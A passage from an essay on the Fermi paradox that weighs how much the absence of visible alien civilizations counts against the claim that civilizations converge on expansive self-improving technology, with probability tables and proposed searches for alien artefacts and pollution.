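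Ivliev's probes are small and mostly dormant, so they wouldn't make a galaxy look different from afar. But he thinks that if even one old civilization within reach had started launching them, some should have arrived here. He concludes that probably none did, and that the main obstacle comes before AI-run industry in space. That would count against the convergence claim, unless technological species are rare to begin with. The inference is weak for now, because people have hardly looked for such probes. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that probes one to ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt undetected.

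### Does an explanation have to cover everyone?

If Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that exponential growth can't last, the absence of visible alien civilizations rules out at most those that expanded quickly and survived. Others may have grown slowly, as many human societies have, or expanded quickly and then collapsed.

Wright and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain enough. The slow colonization they describe needs no population growth at home, only one ship from each settled system every 10,000 years. A perfectly sustainable civilization could send those ships, and would have longer to do it than one that collapsed. They also ask why every fast-growing civilization should collapse before it launches any ships. The same question applies to the burnout that Wong and Bartlett propose.

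Wright and colleagues define the "monocultural fallacy" as taking a reason why one culture might stay at home and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the galaxy's history. Even a single species would probably have many cultures once it had settled several stars, since messages between them would take years. The objection gets stronger as the number of civilizations rises. If each independently has a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none expands is about 90% for ten civilizations and about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

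Garrett's explanation has a similar weakness, since a single civilization could make itself detectable with a long-lasting beacon. UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* reports Schneider and Shostak's suspicion that superintelligent aliens would find us too dull to visit. This idea has the same weakness, since some of them might study even things they find dull.

But the calculation treats civilizations as independent, and they may not be. If ships can't survive the trip between stars, no civilization can make it. Self-improving technology might also make civilizations more alike. The astronomer Sergey Popov, whose argument Ivliev discusses, suggests that rational AI would see no point in conquering the galaxy for prestige. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that a civilization might want backups even if it didn't care about prestige. I.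 J. Good's argument about machines designing better machines likewise concerns their ability and doesn't specify their goals. Civilizations could all reach self-improving technology and still use it very differently.

### What if nobody else is there?

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we are so uncertain about the biological steps that we could easily be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Ivliev writes that this dissolves the Fermi paradox, because the silence should no longer surprise us.

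A high average can hide this possibility. Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and we think the chance of a technological civilization on each is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. We would expect a million civilizations in the first case and a thousandth of one in the second, which means almost certainly none. The average is half a million, yet there is about a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty apart from us. Anyone who multiplied single best guesses for each step would miss this.

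The uncertainty about hard steps in evolution is at least this wide. If technological species are so rare that there have been no others, the absence of visible civilizations is almost no evidence of what such species tend to do.

### What the silence rules out

Suppose ten other civilizations arose close enough, and early enough, for us to see them if they became visible. If each had a 90% chance of becoming visible, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so seeing none would not be surprising.

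A civilization's chance of becoming visible depends on how likely it is to reach self-improving technology and how likely it is to then do something we can see. Both probabilities vary in the table, as does the number of civilizations.

| Civilizations within view | Chance that each reaches self-improving technology | Chance that those that do are visible | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% | One in ten billion |
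| 10 | 90% | 11% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 0 | – | – | 100% |

Silence rules out the first row, where civilizations are common, convergent and visible, but it doesn't show which of those three assumptions is wrong. The second and third rows fit the silence equally well, although the convergence claim is true in one and false in the other. An empty galaxy fits best, but only by a factor of three over those two rows, and that factor depends on the numbers chosen.

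How much the silence should reduce someone's belief in convergence therefore depends on what else they believe. Take a person who gives convergence a 50% chance. For simplicity, suppose we would certainly see something if all three assumptions were true and nothing otherwise.

| Confidence that civilizations are common, and separately that they would be visible | Belief in convergence after silence |
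|---|---|
| 10% each | 49.7% |
| 50% each | 43% |
| 90% each | 16% |
| 99% each | 2% |

The absence of visible alien civilizations is a serious problem for anyone who is sure that the galaxy is full of civilizations and that advanced ones are conspicuous. It hardly matters to someone who is unsure about both, and being unsure is easier to defend because we know so little about either.

The absence of visible alien civilizations also means only that past searches haven't found any. Wright and colleagues say radio searches have so far ruled out only certain kinds of signal, at certain strengths, in certain places. Crawford likewise thinks astronomers haven't searched nearly thoroughly enough to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of absence.

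### Searches that could change this

Radio searches can find only civilizations whose signals are passing us now, so they could miss most of those that have ever existed. In Crawford's example, one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 exist at any time, and the nearest is probably thousands of light years away. Yet ten billion have existed altogether, so about one star in ten has had one.

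A search for alien artefacts in the Solar System would cover its entire 4.5-billion-year history. Crawford also recommends searching lunar soil for microscopic specks of unusual alloys. Any civilization active in space would produce debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space, even if the civilization stayed in its own planetary system or was trying to hide. If searches found many such specks from many sources, technological civilizations must have been common. The absence of visible expansion would then be much harder to reconcile with convergence on self-improving technology, unless advanced civilizations are quiet. If sensitive searches found none, spacefaring civilizations have probably been rare, though technological species could still be common if most never became spacefaring.

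Waste heat from a structure around another star would show that at least one civilization had become advanced and conspicuous. Telescopes might instead find many planets with oxygen-rich air and no sign of industry. That would make it unlikely that life is the rare step, but it wouldn't show whether technology is rare, short-lived or hidden.

Industrial pollution in the air of a nearby planet would be the best evidence about how quickly civilizations move beyond our level of technology. Suppose astronomers examined 300 Earth-like planets and found it on one. Even if every such planet has one industrial period in five billion years, that period would have to last about 17 million years on average for us to expect a single find. If it lasted only a century, the chance of finding one would be about one in 170,000. A few extremely long-lived civilizations could produce the same average, so astronomers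 would need several finds to learn what is typical. But even one find would suggest that some civilizations stay at roughly our level for a very long time.
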